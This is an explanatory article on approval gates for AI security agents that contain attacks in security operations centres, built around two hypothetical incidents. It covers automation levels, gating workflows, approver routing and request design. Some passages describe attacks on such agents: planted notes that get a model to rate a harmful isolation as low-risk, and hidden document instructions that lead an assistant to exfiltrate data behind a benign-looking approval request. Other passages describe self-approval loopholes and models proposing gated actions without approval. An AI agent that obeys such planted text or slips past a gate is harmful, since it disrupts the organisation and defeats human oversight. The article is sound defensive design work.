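# Human approval of high-impact actions by AI security agents

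## Containment decisions and who makes them

An AI security agent investigates signs of an attack on an organisation's computers and can propose or carry out defensive actions. Much of its work is containment, which means limiting what an attacker can do next by cutting off a connection, an account or a whole machine, before anyone repairs the damage. Containment can also hurt the organisation, because the attacker may control a machine that the business cannot run without. Many designs therefore include an approval gate, where the agent must stop until an authorised person approves or refuses the action. Specialists disagree about when to use one. Some want the agent to ask before any action that could seriously disrupt the business. Others want it to contain the attack first and have people review the action afterwards, or want to settle its authority before any attack begins.

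In one hypothetical case, the database server that holds an online retailer's payment records connects at 2:50 a.m. to an outside address it has never contacted, and an administrator's account starts copying tables that no scheduled job copies. An attacker appears to control the server, although an unannounced move to a new hosting provider would look much the same. If the retailer takes the server off the network, customers cannot pay until it is reconnected.

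In the second case, a company's finance chief has to release a large payment for an acquisition before the banks close at five. At eleven that morning, someone signs in to the finance chief's account from an unfamiliar device in an unfamiliar country and searches the mailbox for the payment instructions. This could be a thief, or it could be the finance chief, who has flown out to close the deal and is working on a borrowed laptop.

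### From alert to incident

Both signals would arrive first at the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how such a team usually works. Monitoring tools on the network and on individual machines produce alerts. Junior analysts, at tier 1, check each alert against current threats, known weaknesses and the importance of the machine, then discard the false alarms and pass the rest up. Tier 2 investigates in depth and starts repairs, tier 3 handles major incidents and proactively hunts for intruders, and tier 4 manages the centre. There are too few people for the work, which is much of the reason AI appeals to SOCs. Labour takes 80% of SOC budgets, estimates of unfilled security jobs worldwide range from 1.8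 to 4 million, and the many false alarms wear analysts down until they struggle to pick out the real attacks.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or security rules. Because the definition covers imminent harm, the retailer's SOC can declare an incident before any payment records are stolen. To decide whether an alert is an incident, the SOC compares the facts with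 criteria that the organisation wrote beforehand, while allowing for known kinds of false alarm.

After declaring an incident, an organisation still has to decide how to respond. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the machine, the effect on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, and how easily the organisation could recover. They also describe a choice between restoring normal service quickly and leaving the attacker in place for a while to learn more, but warn that the attacker may use the delay to break into other systems.

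Someone has to be responsible for that choice. Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which brings more resources or time to an incident, from elevation, which brings in higher management. Both cases here probably call for elevation. A tier 1 analyst on the night shift may have the technical rights to disconnect the payments server but no authority to stop the company from selling. The analyst also probably doesn't know what an hour without payments costs, or that the acquisition closes today. This is the business context, meaning what a system or person does for the organisation, who depends on it, and what interrupting it now would cost. The people who know most of it work outside the SOC, running payments or finance.

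### Playbooks and agents

SOCs automated part of their response well before language models arrived. The usual tool is a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which applies predefined playbooks that set actions for particular events, such as isolating the source of the event in the network (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). Playbooks draw on business continuity and incident response plans, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre stresses that the automated actions do not replace human responders.

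When security software finds ransomware on a machine, a simple playbook might isolate the machine, open a ticket and notify its user. The person who wrote that rule made the containment decision, perhaps a year before the attack. This makes the playbook predictable, and anyone can read it in advance and object. But the rule applies to a sales laptop and the payments server in the same way, unless its author wrote an exception for the server.

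A security agent built on a language model can respond to a combination of facts that no playbook author foresaw. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts earlier agents, which relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition, with newer ones that can analyse an unfamiliar situation, plan a course of action and adjust defences as an attack develops. In the retailer's case, an agent could look up who normally uses the administrator's account, search the change calendar for a planned migration, check whether other servers had contacted the same address, and then choose among several responses.

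That flexibility means an agent acting alone makes the particular decision during the attack, without a person reviewing it, whereas a playbook applies general decisions that a person made in advance. Xu and colleagues also point out that a model's ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, can do more direct harm once the model can act on them. They also describe "instruction boundary collapse", in which an agent fails to keep its instructions separate from the material it reads. A security agent reads a lot of material that attackers have influenced, including logs, emails and file names.

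### The containment actions, from narrow to broad

Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and most incidents need some form of it. The containment actions available to a SOC differ greatly in how much they cut off.

| Action | What it stops | What it breaks | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one connection | Traffic with one address, such as the one an attacker sends commands from | Any legitimate service at that address | Delete the rule |
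| End login sessions | Use of a stolen session, until the intruder signs in again | Unsaved work; the real user has to sign in again | Nothing to reverse: the user signs in |
| Demand fresh authentication | An intruder who has the password but not the second factor, such as a phone or security key | Work by a user without the phone or key at hand; automated jobs that cannot answer a prompt | The user passes the check, or the SOC withdraws it |
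| Restrict the account on protected machines | The account's use to reach other machines that run the security software | Access to shared files, remote desktops and internal servers | Lift the restriction in the security software |
| Disable the account | New sign-ins wherever the company's user directory controls access | Everything the person does under the account; for an account that software uses, every job that depends on it | Re-enable it, usually with a new password, and wait for all systems to register the change |
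| Isolate the machine | Remote control of the machine, data theft from it over the network, and spread to others | Every person and system that relies on the machine | Release it over its remaining link to the security tools, then reconnect dependent systems and check for half-finished work |

Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts under eradication, the stage after containment. In practice, disabling an account also helps with containment because it limits what the intruder can do next.

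The narrower actions leave more gaps. If the retailer blocks only the suspicious address, an attacker with a second channel into the server carries on, and now knows that someone is watching. For the finance chief, ending all sessions and requiring a new login looks much better. The real finance chief loses a minute approving the login by phone, while a thief with only the password is locked out. But a thief who has already registered a second phone on the account, or who can persuade the finance chief to approve the prompt, can still get in.

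Broad actions have gaps too. Isolating a server cuts its network traffic, but malicious software on it can keep encrypting the disk. Isolation also leaves the administrator's account active, and that account may give access to other servers. Responders therefore often combine actions. When they disable an account, they also end its open sessions, which can otherwise stay active.

Some responses fall between leaving a system alone and cutting it off. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, a control in NIST's catalogue of security measures, includes reducing a system's service in an orderly way, falling back to manual work and switching to alternative technology. The retailer might move payments to a standby database, if it has one the attacker has not reached, or accept orders now and collect the money later. Whether such an option exists can matter more than which containment action the agent recommends.

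### What makes an action high-impact

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. If "high-impact" is defined broadly, people receive a stream of approval requests at all hours, but a narrow definition lets the agent shut down a payments server without approval.

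A workable definition of a high-impact action is a defensive action that would seriously disrupt the business if it were wrong, or that is hard to undo. Containment is wrong when no attacker had compromised the machine or account. The agent's confidence does not lower the stakes, so containing the payments server is a high-impact action even if the agent is 99% sure the server is compromised.

The judgement takes account of three properties: disruption (how much work stops), reach (how many people and systems are affected) and reversibility (how quickly and completely the organisation can return to its previous state). NIST's factors for ranking incidents are similar and include the importance of the machine, the functional effect and recoverability. Nelson and colleagues apply these factors to the harm an attack does, but they can also be applied to the harm a defence does. The superseded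 2012 edition of the NIST guide came closer to covering harm from a defence. Its criteria for choosing a containment strategy, as summarised in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, included the need to keep services available, whether the strategy works partly or fully, and how long it will last. Under *IR-4 Incident Handling*, organisations similarly consider whether a capability to disable a system automatically conflicts with their need to keep operating.

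The impact of isolating a machine depends on what the machine does, so it can't be judged from the name of the action alone. Isolating a sales laptop idles one employee, who can borrow another machine, and an analyst can reverse it in minutes. Isolating the payments server stops every purchase. It may also interrupt payments halfway, so that staff have to work out afterwards which customers paid.

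Technically narrow actions can also have serious consequences. If the agent blocks only the server's link to the card processor, the retailer loses its card payments, just as it would if the agent isolated the whole server.

Timing matters as much as the target. Disabling the finance chief's account on a quiet Sunday is a nuisance, but if it happens on the day of an acquisition, the company may lose the deal. An administrator can re-enable the account in a minute, but that won't reverse a missed deadline. Whether an action is high-impact therefore depends on both its target and its timing. A fixed list of dangerous commands would make the agent wait for approval of many low-impact actions on laptops, yet let it block the card processor without approval.

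### Levels of automation

The vocabulary for dividing such decisions between people and machines is older than the security industry. Its best-known form is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000. In outline it runs:

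1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
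10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds, though they can look identical on a screen. In both, the retailer's on-call manager sees a proposal to isolate the payments server and can accept or refuse it. Suppose the manager is asleep. At level 5, the server stays connected, and any attacker keeps copying records until somebody wakes up. At level 6 with a ten-minute limit, the server goes offline after ten minutes, whether or not the agent was right.

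Doubt probably has a similar effect. A manager who is awake but can't tell whether the agent is right may well do nothing. At level 5 the server would then keep running, while at level 6 the agent would take it down. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that a person oversees their agent, yet get opposite results when that person hesitates.

People who want the agent to ask before taking high-impact actions favor level 5 on this scale. Some commercial products already operate at level 7, where the agent contains the threat first and a human reviews the action afterwards. Settling authority in advance means choosing a level for each kind of action and target before an attack. Some security teams now record these choices in autonomy tables.

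A single number for a system's level of automation can still mislead. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that a system can have a different level at each. A security agent with an approval gate typically gathers and analyses information on its own, leaves the choice of action to a person, and then carries it out. The retailer's manager formally makes the decision at level 5, but does so from evidence the agent selected and a summary it wrote. If the agent never checked the change calendar, the manager will not be shown the planned migration.

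## How an approval gate works, step by step

An approval gate is mostly ordinary workflow software, placed between the agent and the tools that carry out its actions. If the agent holds a credential that can isolate the payments server, it can act without asking for approval, and an attacker can use a planted log entry to manipulate it into skipping the request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run server clusters, prevents this by giving the agent no direct network path to the systems it manages. Every action passes through a gateway, which suspends any call that needs approval.

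In pseudocode, the whole sequence looks roughly like this:

```
action = agent.propose(incident)
tier   = rules.classify(action)         # fixed rules, no language model

if tier is DENY:   log and stop
if tier is ALLOW:  execute, check the result, log, stop

request = save(action, evidence, key_facts, expiry)
for group in approvers_for(action):     # never the target of the action
    answer = pause_until_answer(request, group, minutes=10)
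    if answer: break

if no answer:          apply the timeout default
if answer is REFUSE:   do not execute
if answer is EDIT:     start again with the edited action
if answer is APPROVE:
    if key_facts still hold:  execute once, check the result
    else:                     start again with the new facts
log every step
```

Most of these lines are easy to program. The hard parts are classifying the action, choosing the approvers and deciding which facts must still hold, because a mistake in any of them leaves a gate that appears to work but doesn't.

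### Classifying the action

Suppose that at 2:53 a.m., three minutes after the payments server first contacted the unknown address, the agent recommends isolating the server. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes one way an agent can choose what to recommend. Its prototype scores each possible action as α × containment − β × business impact, where the organisation sets the weights α and β according to how much risk it tolerates. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Isolating a finance workstation (containment 0.92, impact 0.15) scores 0.599, and disabling its user's account scores 0.498.

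A score like this is a poor guide to whether the agent should ask for approval. With the same weights, an isolation that contained the attack equally well but halted the entire business (impact 1.0) would score 0.344, higher than the 0.28 for a harmless block with a containment value of 0.4. Roy and Singh therefore add a separate check, which sends plans with a high projected impact to analysts and lets the others run.

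*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a simple order for that check. Deny rules come first and block some actions outright. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and the remaining actions go to a person. The retailer might forbid the agent from isolating the payments server and its standby at the same time, and allow it to isolate sales laptops. Isolating the payments server alone matches neither rule, so the gate sends that action to a person. The main advantage of this order is that actions nobody thought of when writing the rules also go to a person.

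The rules should be ordinary program logic. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that a language model given the same untrusted material as the request can be manipulated into rating that request low-risk. For example, an intruder who wants to take a shop offline could leave a note on its payments server describing it as a retired test machine. The note might lead the model to allow the server's isolation without human approval, and the defenders would then take the shop offline themselves. A rule that looks up the server in the company's asset register would be unaffected by the note.

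AWS allows a model's assessment as an extra input, provided that fixed rules check it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a reviewing model can flag an ambiguous case but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. It is probably safest to let a model add an approval requirement but never remove one.

Fixed rules also depend on the register being right. If it still lists the payments server as a reporting database, its old role, the rule will misclassify the server every time. AWS recommends combining fixed facts, such as the action and its target, with circumstances at the time of the request, such as the hour, the source location and recent anomalies. The finance chief's account could then need stricter approval on the day of the acquisition, but only if somebody has recorded the acquisition in data the rules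 use.

As a baseline, AWS suggests letting an agent read data without approval, requiring one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for higher-risk ones, such as several reviewers or a separate channel. A SOC that applied this literally would need a person to approve every laptop isolation, including at night. AWS also warns that people who are asked to review everything start approving requests without checking them properly, and it accepts narrow standing permissions for routine operations.

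### Rules in the prompt and rules outside it

A simpler approach is to write the approval rules into the model's instructions and rely on it to follow them. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from the SOC of one financial-sector institution. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, drafted a response plan for each incident by choosing from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outside address, or restore a machine. They could not carry out the plans. Each model handled every incident twice, once with the SOC's rules in its prompt and once without, for a total of 800 plans. Both versions of the prompt marked which actions needed approval. A plan broke the approval rules if it included isolation or restoration without evidence that someone had approved it.

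Adding the rules cut the share of plans with a violation from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Barbieri and colleagues then ran every plan through a checker, a conventional program that compared the proposed actions with the rules and deleted gated actions that lacked approval. It deleted 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) and changed 56% of the plans. No plan lost a step that the SOC's analysts had also taken. In the plans Claude wrote when shown the rules, the share of proposed actions that matched the analysts' rose from 67% to 93%. Three reruns of all 200 incidents gave almost the same totals.

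Barbieri and colleagues don't settle on a reason for Claude's result. The rules may have drawn the model's attention to restoration. The answer format may also have contributed, because it called for a list of actions and seems to have left no room to write "restore this machine once someone approves". A model that listed the step expecting a person to approve it later would have been counted as breaking the rule. If so, the 87% is less alarming than it looks, though a SOC would still need something outside the model to make sure the approval happens.

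The study covers only one institution. Its rules also required containment after a particular sign of remote control, and evidence collection before restoration, but no incident or plan triggered either rule, so the results concern only the approval rules. The comparison with human analysts is also weak. The analysts show no violations, but the researchers had no approval logs for them. They inferred the approvals by translating the analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions, and none of those tasks translated into a restoration.

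In the published counts, the models proposed 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts had not carried out, and the checker deleted exactly as many of each. A "violation" therefore seems to have been a gated action that the analyst on the case didn't take. Deleting those actions was bound to bring the plans closer to the analysts' work, so the improved match is weak evidence that the deletions were wise.

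The main test also deleted gated actions, whereas a live gate would send them to a person. In a side analysis, Barbieri and colleagues treated the 466 actions as deferred for approval. The plans still covered the same analyst steps but matched the analysts' work less closely than after deletion, because the extra actions stayed in. In a SOC, those actions would become 466 approval requests, more than one for every two plans. A real gate would probably produce many more, because the study appears to have treated isolation as already approved wherever the analyst had isolated the machine.

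The contrast between the two methods holds. The same text moved two models in opposite directions, so a SOC that switches models can't assume the text will move the next one the right way. The checker gives the same answer for the same plan, whichever model wrote it.

### Pausing and resuming

When the rules require approval, the workflow has to pause without losing its place, even if the computer running it restarts. As AWS advises, it saves the proposed action and the evidence to permanent storage before notifying anyone, so the approver can open the full record from the notification.

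AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes how Step Functions, Amazon's workflow service, pauses a workflow. The workflow creates a task token, a long random string that identifies the paused step, and puts it in a message to an approval application. It then waits for up to a year, unless someone sets a shorter limit. When the approver decides, the application sends the token back with a call that reports success or failure, and the workflow continues down the matching branch. A token sent from a different AWS account doesn't work, so stealing the token is not enough to release the action.

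The approver never handles the token. The application holds the credentials for returning it, so the application must also verify who is pressing the button. The workflow in AWS's worked example, *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, skips this check and emails the approver one link to approve and another to reject. Anyone who can open the mailbox can then make the decision, and a mail filter that opens links to check them for malware might also trigger one. That is fine for a demonstration, but an application guarding the payments server should make the approver sign in, preferably with a physical security key.

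Step Functions has two time limits for a paused step. The heartbeat limit fails the step if no heartbeat arrives within a set interval, which is ten minutes in AWS's example. According to AWS's *send-task-heartbeat*, the application can restart this interval by reporting that the task is still making progress, while a separate timeout caps the total duration. The overall timeout should set the deadline for a human decision, because a badly written approval page left open in a browser could keep sending heartbeats when nobody is reviewing the request. When a step times out, Step Functions generates a new token, so any later attempt needs a new request.

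If no reviewer responds before the timeout, the workflow can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or apply a default. AWS describes blocking the operation as the usual safe fallback. That makes sense for a bank transfer or a deletion, but blocking a containment action leaves a possible attacker connected, so the right default depends on how much harm a delay could do.

### Routing the request

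Someone has to receive the request at 2:54 a.m. The owner of the payments system knows what an hour offline would cost, and the on-call security lead can judge the evidence, but perhaps only the executive on duty has the authority to halt sales. NIST's incident guide allows for all three. It notes that leadership may hold the authority over high-impact responses, such as shutting down critical services, and that the owners of affected systems have useful views on priorities. It also says an organisation's policy should name the roles that can disconnect equipment. If an outside firm staffs the SOC at night, its contract should state whether the firm may switch services off.

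The retailer might ask the security lead and the system owner for approval at the same time, and ask the executive if either doesn't answer. Each additional approver reduces the chance of a wrong isolation but increases the risk of delay. If each of the two has an 80% chance of answering a night call within ten minutes, independently of the other, the chance that both answer in time is only 64%.

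Splunk, which sells security software, documents this kind of routing in its SOAR product. Administrators assign approvers to each asset, such as a firewall, and can require a minimum number of approvals. If too few primary approvers respond before the deadline, the request moves to secondary approvers with a new deadline. It then goes to executives, and if they don't act either, it expires and the action does not run. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* describes how administrators can set the response time, in minutes, for each severity level. With ten minutes per stage, an unanswered request would expire after half an hour.

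Some of Splunk's other rules could surprise a SOC. Splunk immediately runs every action on an asset with no assigned approvers, so a tool that can isolate the payments server has no gate until somebody assigns it an approver. A single refusal from a primary approver stops the action, so if a manager woken at three in the morning refuses out of uncertainty, that decision is final and the executive never sees the request. Splunk also offers automatic self-approval, which approves an action when the user who started it is allowed to approve it. If the agent ran under such a user's account, Splunk could approve its actions without human review. The agent should therefore have its own account, and that account should never be on a list of approvers.

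### When the target is the finance chief

When the agent proposes at eleven in the morning to disable the finance chief's account, the request needs different routing. A rule that sends each request to the owner of the affected system may well send this one to the finance chief. If a thief controls the account, the thief could receive the request, refuse it, and learn that the SOC is watching.

An approval request sent through the company's usual chat or email may warn the attacker minutes before the action. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that CISA and its partners last updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their IT help desks. Its members often search a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and Exchange email for conversations about their intrusion, and they frequently join the calls on which responders discuss how to remove them.

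The request should instead go through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control, such as phone numbers the SOC collected beforehand and keeps outside the company directory, or a paging service with its own logins. Signing in with a second factor is also weak proof of identity. CISA reports that Scattered Spider registers its own authentication tokens on stolen accounts and poses as employees to persuade help desks to move those employees' authentication to devices the group controls.

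A phone call to the finance chief is better, but the group also persuades mobile carriers to transfer victims' numbers to its own SIM cards. A colleague on the deal team who is in the same room could settle the matter more reliably. The approver should weigh whatever the finance chief tells the SOC as evidence, but the approver should be someone other than the finance chief. Even the real finance chief is a poor judge, with a payment due by five and every reason to keep the account running.

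In this case, the chief executive or another executive on duty could decide, with advice from the security lead. The routing rule should exclude the target account's owner and anyone to whom that account has delegated approvals. Splunk lets an approver pass a vote to other users. If the finance chief were the executive on duty, a thief using the finance chief's account could pass the vote to a second stolen account.

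Attackers can exploit the approval prompt itself. CISA describes attackers who send an employee login prompts over and over until the employee presses "Accept". An approval that takes one tap on a phone makes it easy to do the same, especially for someone who has already had four requests that night. Making the approver sign in and type the name of the machine or account would make reflexive approval harder, though it would add perhaps half a minute to each request.

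### Checking again before acting

At 3:04 a.m., the security lead and the system owner approve the isolation that the agent proposed at 2:53. They approved that specific action based on the facts at 2:53, and both the action and the facts can change before the command runs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several ways this happens: the evidence expires, the system's condition changes, a new policy version takes effect, or something modifies the action after the decision.

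The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* guards against modified actions by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of the exact tool and its settings. It attaches the approval to that hash and sets an expiry time. An approval to isolate one server can't authorise isolating another, because the hash would differ.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some agent tools let the approver answer only yes or no, while others let them edit the action before approving it. The security lead might replace the isolation with a block on the outside address and a suspension of the administrator's account. Editing is often the most useful response, but the edited version is a new action, so it too has to pass the rules from the start.

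A fingerprint covers only the action, not the circumstances around it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties each approval to the current state of the task and allows it to be used only once, so a retry can't run the action twice. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. At the retailer, the two approvers may have agreed to the isolation because a standby database could take over payments. If the standby fails at 2:59, isolation would leave customers unable to buy anything, and the gate should return the request to the approvers with this new information.

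*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this check at the moment of execution and tests it on 42 scripted cases. The system identified 15 approvals that had become invalid after someone gave them. It held back 14 of those actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system revisited none of the 15 because the researchers had designed it to check only at the time of approval. The test shows that the mechanism works as specified, but it doesn't measure how often approvals go stale in a real SOC. Compensation also has limits in this setting, because reconnecting a wrongly isolated server won't bring back customers who bought elsewhere.

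The recheck can be too strict as well. An active intruder constantly changes the server's condition, so if any change cancelled the approval, the isolation might never happen. Bhadane and colleagues tie the approval only to the facts that mattered to the decision. For the payments server, those would include the state of the standby, the server's role and any newly recorded migration. New signs of theft strengthen the case for isolation, so they shouldn't send the request back.

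### Confirming the result and logging it

The server may still be online after the security software accepts the isolation command. The software on the machine could have crashed, or an intruder with administrator rights could have switched it off. The gate should check from outside the server that other machines can no longer reach it and that traffic to the unknown address has stopped. It should also check that the standby is taking payments.

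*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording the technical result separately from the human decision. If an approved block fails because of a firewall error, a single status of "not done" would look the same as a refusal. The next shift might then leave the server alone because they think a manager refused the block.

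Roy and Singh propose a design that goes further. It rehearses each action in a dry run, keeps a way to reverse it, and afterwards compares new alerts with the action's intended result. They tested only the reasoning stages in their prototype, using 5,000 login events and an invented network of 50 machines, so the execution stages remain a proposal. An agent also needs a rule for stopping when an action doesn't help. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it.

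The log should let someone reconstruct all of this later. AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The gap between the two times measures how long the approver took to respond. Step Functions records the workflow's steps, including timeouts, but the approval application has to add who decided and why. OpenAI's minimum list also includes the agent's identity and task, the person or system that started the work, the relevant policy, and what the action changed, with sensitive content removed or minimized.

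An attacker would find this log valuable because it describes what the defenders know and how they decide. NIST's guide advises protecting the confidentiality and integrity of response records and limiting access to authorised staff. For an approval gate, that should also mean the agent can add entries but can't change old ones, and an account under investigation can't read the log. The log should record refusals and expired requests as well as approvals. Otherwise, the retailer couldn't tell how often a request expired while the payments server was still sending data to an unknown address.

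## What the approver needs to see

An approval gate can reach the right person within a minute and still produce a bad decision, because the approver may have too little to go on. Suppose this message reaches the retailer's security lead at 2:54 a.m.:

> CRITICAL. Severity 9.4/10. Unusual outbound transfer from PAY-DB-01. Isolate host? Approve / Refuse

The security lead can't tell from this message whether there is an attack, because a move to a new hosting provider could trigger the same alert. A harmless migration can also score 9.4, since severity scores usually rate how bad the suspected attack would be if it were real. The message also leaves out that PAY-DB-01 handles all the payments, that a standby could take over, and that a smaller step might be enough. It doesn't estimate how much data would leave during a ten-minute wait for the hosting team to call back. The security lead has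 to look all of this up or guess from the word "critical".

A fuller request might look like this:

> **Isolate PAY-DB-01, the live payments database? Decide by 3:04 a.m.**
> If nobody answers, the server stays online and the request goes to the executive on duty.
>
> **Signs of an attack:** Since 2:50 the server has sent 6 GB to an address it had never contacted. An administrator's account is copying payment tables that no scheduled job copies.
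>
> **Signs of something harmless:** The address belongs to a hosting company. The account signed in from its usual computer.
>
> **Not settled:** The change calendar lists no migration, but nobody has updated it since Friday. The hosting team hasn't answered. A confirmed migration would reverse the recommendation.
>
> **If you isolate it:** The website and app can't take payments for about 5 minutes, until the standby takes over (working at 2:52). That is about 10 orders at this hour. Staff may have to check interrupted payments by hand.
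>
> **If you wait:** At the current rate, the copying finishes at about 3:20.
>
> **Smaller step:** Block the address and suspend the account. Payments continue, but an intruder with a second way in could carry on.
>
> **To undo:** Reconnecting takes about 10 minutes.
>
> **The agent recommends isolation** because the account could have opened other ways in.
>
> Approve / Refuse / Take the smaller step / See the evidence

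*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much extra context in an approval request matters, using an office assistant instead of a security agent. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who sees only the last step.

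Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its settings | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
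| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjustment, the last display cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The extra 17 seconds compared with the bare description hardly matter with a ten-minute deadline.

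The fall in legitimate approvals might matter more. Wrongly refusing a request in an office usually means some repeated work, but in a SOC it can leave a real attacker connected. The volunteers came from social media and saw harmful requests far more often than an approver normally would, so the percentages won't carry over to a SOC.

### The parts of the request

The approval request should show the action and its target as they appear in the command that the gate will run. If the agent writes in its summary that it is "restricting" the payments server, but the command isolates it, the approver has agreed to a different action from the one that will run. Hossain and colleagues therefore take these details from a trusted record that is independent of the agent's account. The server also needs a plain description next to its name, because a tired approver can easily confuse PAY-DB-01 with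 PAY-DB-10.

Two or three strong pieces of evidence each for and against an attack are more useful than a long list. The evidence against is harder to get, because the agent has usually already reached a verdict, and asking it to check its own work may make things worse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. One design, which reviewed and revised its own verdicts, corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Another, which wrote its own checking questions, corrected 25 errors but made 132 correct verdicts wrong.

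Their own design has one agent propose a verdict, a second challenge it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decide. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, against 40.4% for the best of the other five, though it sent more alerts to analysts. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the results might differ for other kinds of attack. Still, having a separate agent write the "signs of something harmless" line seems sensible.

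The agent should also list what it looked for and didn't find. An empty search can mean that the agent looked in the wrong place or that the log is incomplete. In that experiment, four of the five designs treated missing records as a sign that attacks were harmless, and dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches returned nothing. On the payments server, a real migration could look like theft if the change calendar has no entry for it. The sample request therefore says when the calendar was last updated, along with the search result.

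The request should quantify the harm from waiting where possible, such as by giving the rate at which data is leaving and when the copying will finish. The security lead can't tell from the word "urgent" whether there is time for one more phone call. If the agent can't estimate the harm, the request should show that, because an approver may otherwise take a missing figure to mean waiting is safe.

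Without a narrower alternative, the approver has to choose between shutting down the server and doing nothing. An agent may also propose a broad action because it lacks information. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) gives an example involving a software flaw discovered after the model was trained. Given only the logs, the model proposes isolating the machine. When the system also retrieves information about the flaw, the model proposes fixes specific to it. This example isn't a measured result, but it is a good reason to make the agent explain why a narrower action wouldn't be enough.

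The line on undoing the action should separate what the SOC can reverse, such as a disconnection, from what it can't, such as lost sales. The request should state the timeout default next to the deadline, so that an approver who is still unsure as the deadline nears knows what will happen if they don't answer.

### Where the business context comes from

The agent has to assemble the business context from records that other departments keep for their own purposes. In Roy and Singh's AgentSOC design, a central store combines asset records, maps of the network and of who can access what, and business impact figures. They stress that an organisation has to keep this store current. Their prototype used simplified estimates of business impact, but a live system would need current operational figures.

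Each source goes wrong in its own way:

| What the approver needs | Usual source | How it goes stale or missing | How the request can show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server does | Asset inventory | A team gives the server a new job and doesn't update the entry | "Payments database; owner confirmed 12 May" |
| Who depends on it | Dependency map | A map built from recent traffic misses yearly jobs and backup links | "Website and app, from 30 days of traffic; rarer uses unknown" |
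| What the person does and who can stand in | Staff directory | It lists job titles but not leave, temporary cover or authority at the bank | "Deputy listed; payment limit not confirmed" |
| Whether this is planned work | Change calendar | Engineers skip it in an emergency, or postpone work and leave the old date | "No entry found; last updated Friday" |
| What the business is doing now | Transaction schedule | Dates move, and confidential deals stay off it | "Payment due 5 p.m.; treasury confirmed 9:40 a.m." |

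Dating an inventory entry only partly solves the problem, because an entry can be wrong after a week or still right after three years. Comparing sources gives a better warning. If the inventory lists PAY-DB-01 as a reporting database but the website sends it every order, the agent should show both facts in the request instead of choosing one without telling the approver.

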